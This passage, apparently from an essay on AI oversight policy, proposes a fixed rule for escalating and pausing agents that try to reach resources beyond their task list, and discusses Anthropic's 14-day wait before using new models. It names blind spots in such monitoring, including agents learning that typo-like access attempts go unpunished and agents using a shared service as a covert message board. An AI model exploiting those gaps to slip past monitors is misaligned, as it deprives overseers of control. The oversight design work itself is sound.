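| Condition | An agent tries to reach a folder, account or network address that is not on the list for its task, whether or not it succeeds. |
| Owner | The monitoring system sends the case to the safety responder named on the rota. If that person does not accept it within 10 minutes, it goes to a named deputy. |
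| Time limit | The responder has 30 minutes from the attempt to record an explanation and the evidence for it. |
| Default | If there is no recorded explanation by then, the system pauses the agent. A second person must approve any restart. |
| False alarms | Anyone may also open a case because they are worried. Managers may not count false alarms against staff. |
| Missed cases | Every four weeks, people who did not handle the cases reread 100 closed cases and 100 logs that produced no alert. |

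At 3:12 the system would open a case, even if nobody had read the log. The responder would compare the folder's name with the agent's instructions and look for similar attempts by other agents. If the name was one letter different from that of a folder the agent was supposed to use, the responder could record that and close the case. If there was still no explanation at 3:42, the system would pause the agent. It would have to avoid leaving the database half reorganised, or the pause could do more damage than the agent had.

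The engineer would no longer have to decide what "significant" means. If her colleague found a similar entry a week later, he or she could read the responder's explanation of the first one instead of relying on the engineer's opinion.

This might be a lot of work. If agents make 300 such attempts a week and each takes ten minutes to check, responders will need 50 hours a week. A filter that automatically closes the 80% that look like obvious typing errors would leave them 60 cases, which take ten hours. But over four weeks the filter would close 960 cases. If reviewers reread a random 100 of those and found nothing wrong, as many as 26 of the 960 could still be real problems, at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent might also learn in training that attempts resembling typing errors have no consequences.

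Much of the judgment would remain, though some would move. Somebody has to write the list for each task, and a busy team could list every folder in the company, in which case the trigger would never fire. The responder has to decide whether an explanation is good enough, and the second person has to decide whether a restart is safe. The trigger also wouldn't have caught OpenAI's agents using a shared service as a message board if that service had been on their list. Somebody would have had to open a case because they were worried, as MERIT's nurses could.

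The company could test the rule by introducing it team by team in random order, as the Saudi researchers did with hospital wards. It could plant harmless imitations of dangerous behaviour in the logs, then compare how many the teams caught under the old and new rules, how long they took and how many runs they paused unnecessarily.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has begun experimenting with a simpler kind of fixed rule. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which makes AI models more powerful.

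The 14-day wait applies even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. A researcher who is eager to use the model can't shorten the wait by arguing that a worrying result is insignificant, and colleagues get two weeks to find problems. However, the length of the wait doesn't depend on how many concerns the model raises. People at Anthropic still have to decide which models count as new frontier models, when the 14 days begin, and what to do if the tests are inconclusive on the last day. If the default is to put the model into use at that point, the rule favours going ahead despite the uncertainty.

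No one has measured the effect of the wait yet. Amodei announced it on 30 November, so by 5 December no wait that began after the announcement could have ended. Anthropic could later publish how many serious problems its staff found during each wait, how many they found only afterwards, and whether any of them led it to extend the wait. If staff never find serious problems in the first 14 days but often do in the following month, the wait is probably too short or staff are using it badly.
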